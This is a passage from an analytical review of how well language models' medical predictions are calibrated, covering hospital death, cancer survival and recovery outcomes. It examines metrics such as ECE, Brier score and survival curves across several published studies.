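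A calibration curve plots groups like these with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A group lies on the diagonal if the two are equal, above it if more patients died than predicted, and below it if fewer did. All four EuroSCORE II points lie above the diagonal. The split model from the first section, which predicted the right number of deaths overall, would have one point far above the diagonal and one far below.

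### What ECE and the Brier score leave out

To see what the ECE loses by ignoring direction, divide the total error into a pessimistic part, from groups with too many predicted deaths, and an optimistic part, from groups with too few. Both parts are positive numbers, weighted by group size:

signed error = pessimistic part − optimistic part

ECE = pessimistic part + optimistic part

The ECE therefore equals the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate only when one of the two parts is zero, meaning that no group errs in the opposite direction to the rest. Readers can calculate both parts if a study reports the average prediction and the observed rate along with the ECE, but usually not from the ECE alone.

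A predicted risk can't fall below zero, so the part of the ECE that comes from predicting too few deaths can't be larger than the observed death rate. If 3% of patients die and the ECE is 40 points, at least 37 of those points must come from predicting too many deaths.

The Brier score also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low, because it squares each error. Suppose 20% of patients die, with a death counted as 1 and a survival as 0. Predicting a 10% risk for everyone, which is half the actual rate, scores 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17. Predicting 30% for everyone, which is one and a half times the actual rate, gives the same score, 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.17.

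The Brier score, where lower is better, also mixes calibration with discrimination, so a model that ranks patients usefully can score worse than one that can't rank them at all. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a non-language model that predicted deaths in intensive care scored 0.174. Giving every patient the observed death rate would have scored 0.105. The developers had trained the model as though deaths and survivals were equally common, which inflated its predictions. Rescaling the predictions without changing the order of the patients lowered the score to 0.088.

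### MedJev's twelve predicted deaths for every real one

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports all the numbers needed to find whether the model predicted too many or too few deaths. MedJev is an open language model that runs on a laptop. It gives a probability for each of a question's fixed options instead of writing an answer. In the test of hospital deaths, MedJev received the records of adults who were still in a Boston hospital 24 hours after admission and estimated the probability that each patient would die before discharge.

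MedJev ranked patients very well, with an AUC of 0.926. A conventional classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on up to 1,000 local patients reached 0.902, though the difference could be due to chance. But MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, twelve times the actual death rate of 2.6%, which gives a signed error of +28.6 points.

The ECE was also 28.6 points (0.286), so nearly all of the error is pessimistic. Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, the optimistic part is less than a tenth of a point. No sizeable group of patients therefore had a predicted risk that was much too low, though MedJev may still have understated the risk for some patients, because errors within a group can cancel out.

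Qwen3.5-9B, the general model MedJev is based on, did worse, with an ECE of 42.6 points for hospital deaths. Since only 2.6% of patients died, its average predicted risk must have been between 40% and 45%. The extra training that produced MedJev reduced this overestimate, but most of it remained. Some of that training used notes from the same Boston hospital, which may have improved the model's ranking of patients, but MedJev still overestimated how often patients there die.

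MedJev's probabilities were much better calibrated on three sets of medical exam and case questions, with an ECE between 3 and 6 points. On an exam, the probability measures how likely the chosen answer is to be correct, but for patients it has to match how often the outcome occurs in a particular hospital, which can't be determined from one patient's record. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore poor evidence of good calibration on patients. Lee and colleagues largely removed the error by adjusting the probabilities with local outcomes, which a later section covers.

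### Good ranking on the wrong scale

MedJev's combination of good ranking and badly scaled probabilities is common. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on 31 datasets from medicine, finance, transport and other fields. They converted up to 1,000 rows of each dataset into text, asked a question with two lettered answers and recorded the model's probability for each letter. The median ECE was large, at 24 points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama-3.1-8B.

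Earlier work had mostly described such errors as overconfidence, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low. Ren and colleagues found that many calibration curves instead lay entirely on one side of the diagonal, meaning that a model's probabilities for a task were consistently too high or consistently too low, even when it ranked the cases well. The probabilities reflected which features made an outcome more likely but not how common the outcome was. This is a tilt in the sense used here, but its direction varied between tasks, so it isn't a general bias towards predicting bad outcomes.

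One of the 31 tasks was to predict which critically ill patients would die in hospital.

| Model | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 14 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 30 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 54 points |

Among the four models predicting hospital deaths, those that ranked patients better also had smaller errors. But on a task about sepsis in intensive care, GPT-4o-mini had an ECE of only 3 points and an AUC of 0.59, barely better than chance. A model can match the overall rate of a disease and still be of little use for finding the patients who have it. The ECE figures for hospital deaths also don't show whether the models predicted too many deaths or too few.

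A hospital also cannot assume that a model that performs well on one question will perform well on another. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUC, and differences between questions about the same dataset accounted for the rest. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports that predictions of how long patients will live were often miscalibrated, which the next section discusses.

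### How wording and examples changed the number of predicted deaths

The wording of a prompt can affect how pessimistic a model seems more than the patients do. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a popular technique in which the researcher shows the model several similar patients and their outcomes before asking about a new patient. Anil and colleagues had earlier reported that this improved predictions for people with cancer, but they had not checked whether showing the model randomly chosen patients would work as well.

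Zhan and colleagues used 14,164 records of adults with one of 11 cancers who left the Boston hospital alive. Within 90 days, 2,282 of the patients (16.1%) had died. The death rate ranged from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. The researchers held back 5,666 of the records for the final test. The model, Qwen3-8B, read each patient's discharge summary and had to answer POSITIVE for survival beyond 90 days or NEGATIVE for death. The risk score was the probability of NEGATIVE divided by the combined probability of the two answers, and a score of at least 50% counted as a prediction of death.

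The researchers tried two zero-shot wordings, then added five examples to the second one. The table shows averages over the 11 cancers. The last row shows the result of predicting survival for everyone and is partly calculated from the published death rates.

| Prompt | Predicted to die | AUC | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no examples | 69% | 0.828 | 46.9% | 0.504 |
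| Clearer wording, no examples | 36% | 0.858 | 75.1% | 0.227 |
| Clearer wording, five random patients | 18% | 0.809 | 82.7% | 0.145 |
| Clearer wording, five similar patients | 18% | 0.818 | 82.8% | 0.144 |
| Survival for everyone | 0% | 0.5 | 83.6% | 0.164 |

The original wording asked the model to "classify the 90 day survival outlook" as POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, but didn't say that NEGATIVE meant death within 90 days. Someone with pancreatic cancer who will probably live another six months has a bad outlook, so NEGATIVE is a sensible answer to the question as worded, but the scoring counts it as an incorrect prediction of death. Patients who died generally had higher scores (AUC 0.828), which shows that the model did treat NEGATIVE as the worse answer. Much of the apparent pessimism may therefore come from the vague question. The clearer wording defined both answers, but it also asked the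 model to consider the tumour's progression and response to treatment, so the definitions may not explain the whole change.

Adding examples halved the share of patients predicted to die, bringing it close to the observed 16%, but made the ranking worse. With differences pooled across cancers, the AUC was 0.034 lower with similar patients as examples and 0.043 lower with random ones than with the same wording and no examples. By the study's preset standard, similar patients were no more useful than random ones. When a better tool was used to find similar patients, they gave a better ranking than random ones, but the discharge summary alone still gave the best.

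Accuracy rose anyway because most of these patients survive, so reducing false alarms raised accuracy more than missing deaths lowered it. The published averages imply that among 1,000 patients, of whom 164 die, the model without examples caught about 136 of the deaths and raised about 221 false alarms. With similar patients as examples, it caught about 87 deaths and raised about 95 false alarms. It therefore raised about 126 fewer false alarms but missed about 50 more deaths, and accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. Predicting survival for everyone was even more accurate on average, but it would identify no patients who needed an early follow-up visit. Zhan and colleagues also raised accuracy above the level reached with examples just by moving the cut-off, which a later section discusses.

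The examples seem to have worked by showing the model how rare death was. Five patients chosen at random include 0.8 deaths on average, and in 46% of the prompts with random examples, all five had survived. Zhan and colleagues estimated how much weight the model gave to its own reading of the summary and how much to the number of deaths among the examples. If the examples had had no effect, the weights would have been 1 and 0. With similar patients as examples, they were 0.55 and 0.43. Random examples also moved the answer towards their own outcomes, even though those outcomes had no bearing on the patient being assessed.

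This also helps explain why the ranking got worse. The number of deaths among five similar patients had an AUC of 0.72 when used alone, and it partly replaced the model's reading of the summary, which had a higher AUC of 0.86. The longer prompt may also have contributed, since adding five summaries made it about six times as long.

### Counting predicted deaths

The 36% predicted to die is the share of patients with scores above a cut-off, not the average predicted risk, so subtracting the 16% who died doesn't show that the model was pessimistic by 20 points. A cut-off can make accurate predictions look optimistic, as in the earlier sepsis example, or pessimistic. If a model correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 60% risk of death, a cut-off of 50% produces 1,000 predicted deaths, but only 600 patients die.

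The share of patients with scores of at least 50% sets a lower limit on the average score. With the clearer wording, that share was 36%, so the average was at least 18%, even if every other patient scored zero. The predictions were therefore too pessimistic on average, by at least one or two percentage points. With the original wording, the average was at least 34%, which is at least 18 points above the death rate. With examples, the lower limit is only 9%, which is below the death rate, so the predictions could have been too pessimistic or too optimistic on average.

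The true averages were probably well above these limits, because the most accurate cut-offs were 99.8% or higher, which suggests that many scores were close to 100%. Zhan and colleagues warn against reading the scores as probabilities, and their Brier scores support the warning. Predicting the average death rate for each patient's type of cancer would have given a Brier score of about 0.13, better than Qwen3-8B's score with any prompt in the table.

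### Too few deaths after cardiac arrest

A study of an older model shows how the same answers can look optimistic or accurate depending on what researchers count. In *Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model*, Amacher, Arpagaus and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 sixteen facts about each of 713 patients in a Swiss intensive care unit whose hearts had stopped and restarted. They asked whether each patient would survive to leave hospital, requesting both a yes-or-no answer and a percentage. They ran each case three times, then averaged the percentages and took the majority yes-or-no answer.

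GPT-4's average predicted risk of death was 44%, and 43% of the patients died, so its percentages had almost no overall bias toward optimism or pessimism. Its AUC of 0.85 was about as good as those of three established scoring systems. But its yes-or-no answers predicted only 229 deaths, and 309 patients died. Of the 484 patients it predicted would survive, 115 died. GPT-4 would look overoptimistic to anyone who saw only the yes-or-no answers, and those 115 patients would have received false reassurance, even though the percentages were right on average.

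For brain damage, GPT-4 erred in the other direction, predicting too many poor outcomes, which Amacher and colleagues defined as severe disability, permanent coma or death. It put the average risk at 61%, while 54% of patients had such an outcome. Its yes-or-no answers predicted a poor outcome for 506 patients, but 387 had one. For the same patients, its average estimate of the risk of death was about right, but its yes-or-no answers predicted too few deaths.

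Cardiac arrest also complicates the comparison with actual deaths. Amacher and colleagues note that most patients who reach intensive care and then die do so after doctors withdraw life support because they expect severe brain damage. If doctors withdraw it too early from some patients who might have recovered, the death rate reflects the doctors' pessimism as well as the illness. A model that matches this rate may look well calibrated even though its predictions are too pessimistic in the same way.

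### Too many deaths in other hospital studies

Studies of other patients mostly suggest that models are pessimistic. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models in Intensive Care Unit Mortality* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant, a commercial OpenAI model, on 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom (19.7%) died in hospital. When given no examples, the model predicted a risk of at least 50% for 83 of the patients who died, but also for about 154 of the 349 who survived. Together these were 54% of all the patients, so the model's average prediction was at least 27%, which is at least 7 points above the actual death rate.

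Kuo and colleagues then showed the model only examples of patients who had died, and the share predicted to die rose to 69%. The share had fallen when Zhan and colleagues showed mostly survivors, so in both studies the predictions shifted towards the outcomes in the examples. Asking GPT-5.3 Instant to reason step by step lowered the share to 46%, which still implies that its predictions were pessimistic on average. Kuo and colleagues submitted all 435 patients in a single batch, so the model may have considered each case less carefully than if it had been submitted separately.

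*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* reports a more extreme result. A GPT model using clinical notes correctly identified about 94% of the patients who died in hospital but only about 22% of those who survived. It therefore predicted death for at least 78% of patients, whatever the true death rate was. The researchers suggest that this caution could help staff pick out a manageable group for closer attention, but a group that includes nearly four in five survivors is unlikely to be manageable.

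Other studies give only partial evidence of a bias toward optimism or pessimism. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, GPT-4 gave an average 90-day risk of death of 55.1% to patients who died and 31.5% to those who survived. These predictions would be right on average only if about 41% of the patients died, and too pessimistic if fewer did. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* examined predictions of a serious complication of brain haemorrhage rather than predictions of death. The model slightly overestimated the risk in the later phases of care. It gave false reassurance less often than clinicians did, but mainly because it rarely called anyone low-risk.

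A model can predict a lower risk of death without being overoptimistic. In *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department*, software built around a language model consistently predicted lower risks of death than the language model alone, and it also ranked the patients better. Only 24 of the 250 patients died, so the lower predictions may have been more accurate.

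The next table brings together the studies with enough figures for a comparison, using zero-shot prompts and, for Zhan and colleagues, the clearer wording.

| Study | Outcome | Observed rate | Average prediction | Share predicted to have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Death in hospital | 2.6% | 31.2% | Not given |
| Zhan and colleagues | Death within 90 days | 16% | At least 18% | 36% |
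| Kuo and colleagues | Death in hospital | 19.7% | At least 27% | 54% |
| Amacher and colleagues | Death in hospital | 43% | 44% | 32% |
| Amacher and colleagues | Poor neurological outcome | 54% | 61% | 71% |

The first two rows come from the same Boston hospital, so they are not fully independent. Even so, none of the average predictions is optimistic, and only GPT-4's verdicts on survival show any sign of optimism.

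### Do small models or rare outcomes explain the pessimism?

MedJev and Qwen3-8B are small by current standards, with 9 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But size doesn't seem to be the main cause. Zhan and colleagues repeated their test with Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. It ranked patients slightly better but predicted death for 34% of them, compared with 36% for the smaller model. They ran the larger model in a compressed form, so size wasn't the only difference between the two. Kuo and colleagues found that a commercial model's predictions also tended to be pessimistic.

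The smallest model that Lee and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-2B, had an ECE of 2 points for hospital deaths, compared with 2.6 points for predicting no deaths at all. On all five of their yes-or-no questions, the model's ECE was a little below the rate at which the outcome occurred. A model that leaned towards "no" on every question would produce this pattern, and it would be overoptimistic about deaths. The ECE alone can't confirm that the model leaned this way, but it shows that a small model need not be pessimistic. None of these hospital studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the tilt in those models is unknown.

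The way researchers obtain the probability isn't a sufficient explanation either. Lee and Zhan took it from the answer options and Kuo had the model write a number, but all three found pessimism. However, written probabilities ranked the answers less well in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024), which compared the two methods in six open models, using exam questions and notes about patients' social circumstances. The written probabilities were usually multiples of ten.

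The rarity of the outcomes is a better explanation. When 2.6% of patients die, a model can underestimate the average risk by at most 2.6 points but can overestimate it by as much as 97. Almost any large error will therefore be pessimistic. Lee and colleagues' results for five outcomes fit this explanation.

| Outcome | Observed rate | MedJev's ECE | Qwen3.5-9B's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 29 points | 43 points |
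| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 27 points | 37 points |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 19 points | 35 points |
| Admission, predicted on arrival | 37.9% | 15 points | 22 points |
| Admission, predicted two hours later | 44.9% | 8 points | 14 points |

For both models, the error shrinks steadily as the outcome becomes more common. This would happen if they started from a similar mid-range estimate for every question. The models Gao and colleagues tested did something similar, giving every condition a probability near 33% regardless of its base rate. A model that does this looks pessimistic about rare deaths and optimistic about common ones, even if it has no general bias towards good or bad outcomes. However, the five outcomes also differ in other ways, and for the more common ones the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error.

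Two results suggest that rarity isn't the whole explanation. After cardiac arrest, 54% of patients had poor neurological outcomes. A pull towards the middle should have made GPT-4's estimate lower than that, but it was 61%. In Zhan and colleagues' study, false alarms were not concentrated in the cancers with the fewest deaths. With the clearer wording, Qwen3-8B wrongly predicted death for at least 33% of all the pancreatic cancer patients, of whom 27.4% died, but for at most 12% of all the breast cancer patients, of whom 6.5% died.

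Patients who are very likely to die would provide a better test of whether a model overestimates the risk of death in general or only makes predictions too close to the middle of the range. In Zhan and colleagues' final test, 176 patients had gone from hospital to hospice care, and 149 of them (85%) died within 90 days. If a model's predictions are only too close to the middle, their average for these patients should be below 85%, which would be overoptimistic. If the model overestimates the risk of death in general, the average should be above 85%.

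## Estimates of survival time and recovery

A large 2026 study of five cancers found that a language model's survival predictions were about right for the first few years and too pessimistic after that. Smaller studies have found both excessive optimism and excessive pessimism. In one, a model was too optimistic or somewhat too pessimistic about the same patients, depending on how the researchers told it to work out the answer.

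### Patients who are still alive when the data end

In most survival studies, some patients are still alive when data collection ends, and others have lost touch with the hospital. Statisticians call these patients censored. Gögl and Yau (2025), in *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models*, record how long each patient was followed and whether the follow-up ended in death. For a censored patient, the length of follow-up is only a minimum survival time.

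Mishandling these patients can make an accurate model look biased. Suppose a hospital studies ten patients over two years. Two die in the first year. Four others joined late and are still alive when their data end after one year. One of the remaining four dies in the second year. A researcher who drops the late joiners finds that three of six patients died, a two-year survival rate of 50%. A researcher who counts the late joiners as two-year survivors gets 70%.

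The usual way to handle incomplete follow-up is the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each patient until their follow-up ends. Eight of ten patients survived the first year, and three of the four followed through the second year survived it, so the estimated two-year survival is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. A model that predicted 60% would look ten points too optimistic to a researcher who had estimated 50%, and ten points too pessimistic to one who had estimated 70%.

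Repeating this calculation over time gives a survival curve, which starts at 100% and falls as patients die. Researchers can average a model's predicted curves and draw the result on the same chart. The predictions are too optimistic where their curve lies above the observed one and too pessimistic where it lies below. The area under a curve over ten years is the average number of those years that patients live, so a predicted curve that is five percentage points too low throughout underestimates that average by half a year.

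A single-number prediction of survival time is harder to judge because it could mean the average or the median, which is the time by which half the patients have died. A few patients usually live much longer than the rest, so the median is shorter than the average. If the risk of death stays constant over time, the median is about 69% of the average. A model that gave every patient the correct median would look pessimistic to anyone who compared its answers with the average.

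### Five cancers in two groups of patients

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues at Microsoft and the Providence health network tested survival predictions for patients with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. About 5,000 patients came from MSK-CHORD, a public research dataset, and about 18,000 came from the private records of Providence's 51 hospitals.

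The researchers turned each patient's data into a short description, or vignette, with details such as age, cancer stage, earlier treatment and gene mutations. They asked a language model for the probability that the patient would be alive at 21 points in time, every six months from now to ten years ahead. They tried nine OpenAI models and chose GPT-5.6-Sol, released in July 2026, for the main results. The model received no examples and no training on the task.

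For comparison, the researchers trained a random survival forest for each cancer in each group. This statistical model combines the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, each of which sorts patients by their characteristics. The researchers trained the forests on 80% of the patients and tested both methods on the other 20%.

The table shows the results for which the paper gives exact error figures. The c-index, the ranking score, is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk died first. As with the AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

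| Patients | Died during follow-up | Average error, GPT-5.6-Sol | Average error, forest | Ranking, GPT-5.6-Sol | Ranking, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 35% | 5.52 years | 6.58 years | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 51% | 2.35 years | 2.16 years | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung, Providence | 62% | 4.70 years | 4.32 years | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Colorectal, Providence | 38% | 7.71 years | 6.54 years | Not given | Not given |
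| Pancreatic, Providence | 74% | 2.93 years | 2.77 years | Not given | Not given |

GPT-5.6-Sol's errors were close to the forest's for several cancers, even though the model had no training on these patients. But it ranked patients less well than the forest did for every cancer in both groups. Most of the details in the vignette also did little to improve its estimates. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, its average error was 2.39 years when it was given only the stage and progression of the disease, almost the same as with the full vignette.

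The errors are large for someone planning the rest of their life, although Zambrano Chaves and colleagues call the estimates "surprisingly accurate". For pancreatic cancer at Providence, the average error was 2.9 years, longer than the mean recorded survival of 2.1 years. The errors are also partly uncertain, because some patients were still alive and the researchers used other patients' survival to estimate when they would die. In the prostate cancer group from MSK-CHORD, 65% of the patients were still alive, so most of the comparisons were with estimated dates of death.

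### Pessimism at longer horizons

Like the ECE, the average error doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low, but the survival curves do. GPT-5.6-Sol's average curves were closest to the observed ones during the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five at Providence. After that, the model increasingly underestimated survival for nearly all the cancers in both groups.

The forests often erred in the opposite direction. They overestimated survival at first in both groups, though they became more accurate over time in MSK-CHORD. For breast cancer at Providence and prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, the forest was consistently too optimistic, while GPT-5.6-Sol was consistently too pessimistic. Because both methods made predictions for the same patients, the pessimism was not an unavoidable result of the data.

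The study's design makes the estimated survival times somewhat more pessimistic, but not the curves. GPT-5.6-Sol gave probabilities only up to ten years, so the survival time calculated from them could never exceed ten years, even if the model would have predicted a much longer survival. The estimated dates of death could be up to 30 years away. Comparing the curves at five or eight years avoids this problem.

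The observed curves are also least reliable at long horizons. In MSK-CHORD, mean recorded survival ranged from 1.7 years for pancreatic cancer to 3.2 years for breast cancer, so the later part of the curve must rest on few patients. At Providence, follow-up ended at death or last contact. If the hospitals missed some deaths that happened elsewhere, the observed curves are too high, and an accurate model would look pessimistic.

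The paper contradicts itself on whether GPT-5.6-Sol's survival predictions were well calibrated. It used a test called D-calibration, which takes the chance of survival the model predicted for the time each patient died. If the predicted survival curves are right, these values should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The results section reports that the model failed this test for every cancer in both groups, but the discussion calls it well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence.

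The paper's table of p-values supports the results section. A p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the curves were right, and the study counted anything below 0.05 as a failure. GPT-5.6-Sol's p-value was 0.01 for breast cancer in MSK-CHORD and below 0.001 in the other nine cases, including the two described as well calibrated in the discussion. The forests passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD and for pancreatic cancer at Providence. These p-values don't show the size or direction of an error, and with 9,280 breast cancer patients at Providence, even a small error could cause a failure.

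### Opposite errors for the same patients

*Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* (Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a model overestimating survival. The patients had cancer that had spread and was pressing on the spinal cord. Doctors consider life expectancy when deciding whether to operate on such patients. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4.5 an anonymised summary of each case and asked it to predict survival, first by drawing on the medical literature and then by calculating the Tokuhashi score, an established formula for patients whose cancer has spread to the spine.

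The possible answers were less than six months, six to twelve months, and more than twelve months. The next table is calculated from the published results for 99 patients, 44 of whom lived at least six months. The last row shows the average result of picking one of the three answers at random.

| Method | Correct | Too long | Too short | Predicted to live at least six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
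| ChatGPT, medical literature | 36 | 44 | 19 | 76 |
| ChatGPT, Tokuhashi score | 53 | 19 | 27 | 43 |
| Surgeons, Tokuhashi score | 49 | 17 | 33 | 40 |
| Oncologists' judgement | 47 | 42 | 10 | 78 |
| Random choice | 33 | 41 | 25 | 66 |

When ChatGPT relied on the literature, it predicted that 76 patients would live at least six months, but only 44 did. Using the Tokuhashi score removed this optimism, lowering the prediction to 43, but made the model too pessimistic at twelve months. It predicted that 19 patients would live more than a year, and 31 did. Overall, 19 predictions were too long and 27 were too short, a difference that could be due to chance.

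The literature-based answers were hardly better than random ones and had similar errors. More than half of the patients died within six months, and a wrong answer for any of them can only be too long. So a model with little knowledge of these patients will look optimistic even if it has no bias toward longer survival. The oncologists were also too optimistic, but much more accurate. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* likewise found that doctors overestimated dying patients' survival more often than they underestimated it.

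Grouping patients by how long they lived can also make a model look pessimistic when it isn't. *OncoReason* (2025) tested open models on predicting survival in months and found that one of them, MED42, underestimated survival for the patients who lived longest. But a model that predicted three years for everyone in a group whose average survival is three years would underestimate survival for everyone who lived longer and overestimate it for everyone who lived less, even though its average error would be zero.

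Describing a model's estimates as "optimistic" can also mean only that they are more optimistic than a doctor's. In a pilot with 22 patients who had advanced gastrointestinal cancers, ChatGPT and an oncologist each read one clinic note per patient and estimated the chances of survival at six months, one year, two years and five years. The researchers said ChatGPT tended to give more optimistic estimates. But among patients to whom it gave more than a 75% chance of survival, 87% to 100% survived, depending on the time point, so these predictions were not clearly too high. The oncologist rarely gave such high chances and often underestimated survival.

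The oncologist and ChatGPT were about equally accurate overall, although at one year the oncologist was correct for 20 patients and ChatGPT for 15. With so few patients, that difference could be due to chance. The pilot included only patients whose survival time was known. If that excluded people who were still alive, its results have the same flaw as those of the researcher who dropped the late joiners.

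### Recovery of hearing and movement

*Large Language Models Versus Clinicians in Predicting Recovery* (Taga-Senirli, Harper and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 patients treated for sudden hearing loss with no known cause. Three specialists and three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) rated each patient's chance of recovery as low, moderate or high. One month later, nine patients had recovered fully or partially. The table shows how many patients received each rating from the three models and the most accurate specialist, with the number who recovered in brackets.

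| Rater | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 (0) | 13 (4) | 10 (5) |
| Gemini | 10 (0) | 6 (2) | 14 (7) |
| Claude | 7 (0) | 15 (5) | 8 (4) |
| Most accurate specialist | 9 (0) | 14 (3) | 7 (6) |

The direction of the errors depends on how a "moderate" rating is counted. Taga-Senirli and colleagues counted only a high rating as a prediction of recovery. On that basis, each model was right about 21 patients and wrong about nine. ChatGPT made five optimistic errors and four pessimistic ones, Gemini made seven and two, and Claude made four and five. Only Gemini's errors were much more often optimistic than pessimistic. If a moderate rating also counts as a prediction of recovery, all the errors are optimistic, with 14 for ChatGPT, 11 for Gemini and 14 for Claude.

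Treating the ratings as probabilities avoids this choice but requires assuming a probability for each rating. If low means no chance, moderate a one-in-three chance and high a two-in-three chance, the models' ratings imply 10 or 11 recoveries, close to the actual nine. If the three ratings mean about 17%, 50% and 83%, they imply 15 or 16. The errors are therefore biased towards recovery under most interpretations, but the size of the bias depends on what low, moderate and high mean, which the researchers did not define numerically.

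The comparison also depends on how recovery is defined. In the prompt quoted in the paper, the models are asked about "the likelihood of recovery" without being told how much hearing a patient must regain. Two patients improved slightly but were counted as not recovered. Counting them as recovered would raise the number of recoveries to 11, about what the models' ratings imply on the more cautious reading. Some patients may also have recovered after the first month.

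Model predictions seem more pessimistic for recovery from brain damage. *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy* (Lehmann, Vychopen et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 100 patients who had part of their skull removed to relieve pressure on the brain after a very large stroke. The models had to predict whether each patient would avoid both death and the most severe level of disability, in which a person is bedridden and needs constant care. For outcomes at discharge and up to a year later, they predicted no in 87% to 100% of cases.

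After one year, about 40% of the patients had died. For the models' answers about that date to match the overall results, at least another 47% of the patients, more than three-quarters of the survivors, would have had to be bedridden. That seems unlikely, so the answers were probably too pessimistic. But the models answered only yes or no, so their answers don't show what probabilities they would have given.

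GPT-4 also overestimated the average risk of a poor neurological outcome after cardiac arrest, by seven percentage points. Amacher and colleagues found illogical answers in 8% to 14% of cases, depending on the run. In some, GPT-4 gave a higher probability of surviving with a good neurological outcome than of surviving at all. The researchers asked it to correct these answers before they calculated the averages, so the seven-point overestimate is for predictions already checked for consistency.

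### When the standard is expert opinion

A model that disagrees with experts may still be right. In the hearing-loss study, the most accurate specialist made correct predictions for 87% of the patients but agreed least with the other five raters, so scoring by agreement would have ranked that specialist last. ChatGPT agreed most closely with a specialist who was correct for 77% of the patients.

Early psychiatric studies had only expert opinion as a standard. In *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts*, Elyoseph and Levkovich (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude in August 2023. They gave each model a description of a 24-year-old who had withdrawn from friends, shouted when alone and believed that a neighbour was spying. They collected 20 answers from each model, half about a woman and half about a man, and compared them with an earlier survey of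 Australian mental health professionals and members of the public.

One question was about the most likely result with appropriate professional treatment. ChatGPT-3.5 never chose full recovery. It chose partial recovery half the time, and partial recovery with problems likely to return the other half. Elyoseph and Levkovich called this pessimism "disturbing" because it could discourage patients from starting treatment. They found that the other three models' answers were in line with the professionals' answers.

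That agreement holds only on average. ChatGPT-4 and Bard each chose full recovery in 25% of their answers and Claude in 35%, nearly always with problems likely to return. Among the professionals, the share choosing full recovery ranged from 52% of clinical psychologists to 70% of nurses, mostly with the same qualification. The study placed the six possible results on a scale from best to worst and compared averages. The averages were close because most of the models' answers were in the middle of the range that professionals chose, while the professionals were split between better and worse results.

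The recovery rates cited in the paper's introduction don't clearly support the professionals' predictions. One review found complete recovery in 11% to 33% of people with schizophrenia, and another found that about one in seven met its definition of recovery. If the chance of full recovery is one in seven, it is not the most likely outcome, and a model that never predicts it is right. The comparison with professionals therefore can't show that ChatGPT-3.5 was too pessimistic. Its predictions may still have been inaccurate, because the reviews may define recovery more strictly than the survey did and the person in the vignette seems to be having a first episode.

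Few studies have checked psychiatric predictions against what happened to patients. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies, only five of which dealt with prognosis. Three used vignettes, including one on depression that tested the same four models. The other two used social media posts or personal data such as messages. None of the five used clinical records.

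### Why the results point in different directions

The next table compares the studies in which the direction of the error can be judged, at least roughly, against real outcomes.

| Study | Model | Outcome | Form of answer | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | Survival up to ten years, five cancers | Probabilities over time | Pessimistic at longer horizons |
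| Sharma and colleagues, literature | ChatGPT-4.5 | Survival with spinal cord compression | Three time ranges | Optimistic |
| Sharma and colleagues, Tokuhashi score | ChatGPT-4.5 | Survival with spinal cord compression | Three time ranges | Pessimistic at twelve months |
| Taga-Senirli and colleagues | Three models from 2026 | Hearing after one month | Low, moderate or high | Slightly optimistic on most readings |
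| Lehmann and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Disability after stroke surgery | Yes or no | Probably pessimistic |
| Amacher and colleagues | GPT-4 | Neurological outcome after cardiac arrest | Percentage | Pessimistic |

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-4.5 made different errors about the same patients. A tendency to predict values near the middle of the range, discussed in the previous section for deaths in hospital, would explain more. It would make a model too optimistic about patients who mostly die within six months, too pessimistic about those who mostly live for many years, and too optimistic about hearing loss if only 30% of patients recover. It does not explain GPT-4's predictions after cardiac arrest, as noted in that section.

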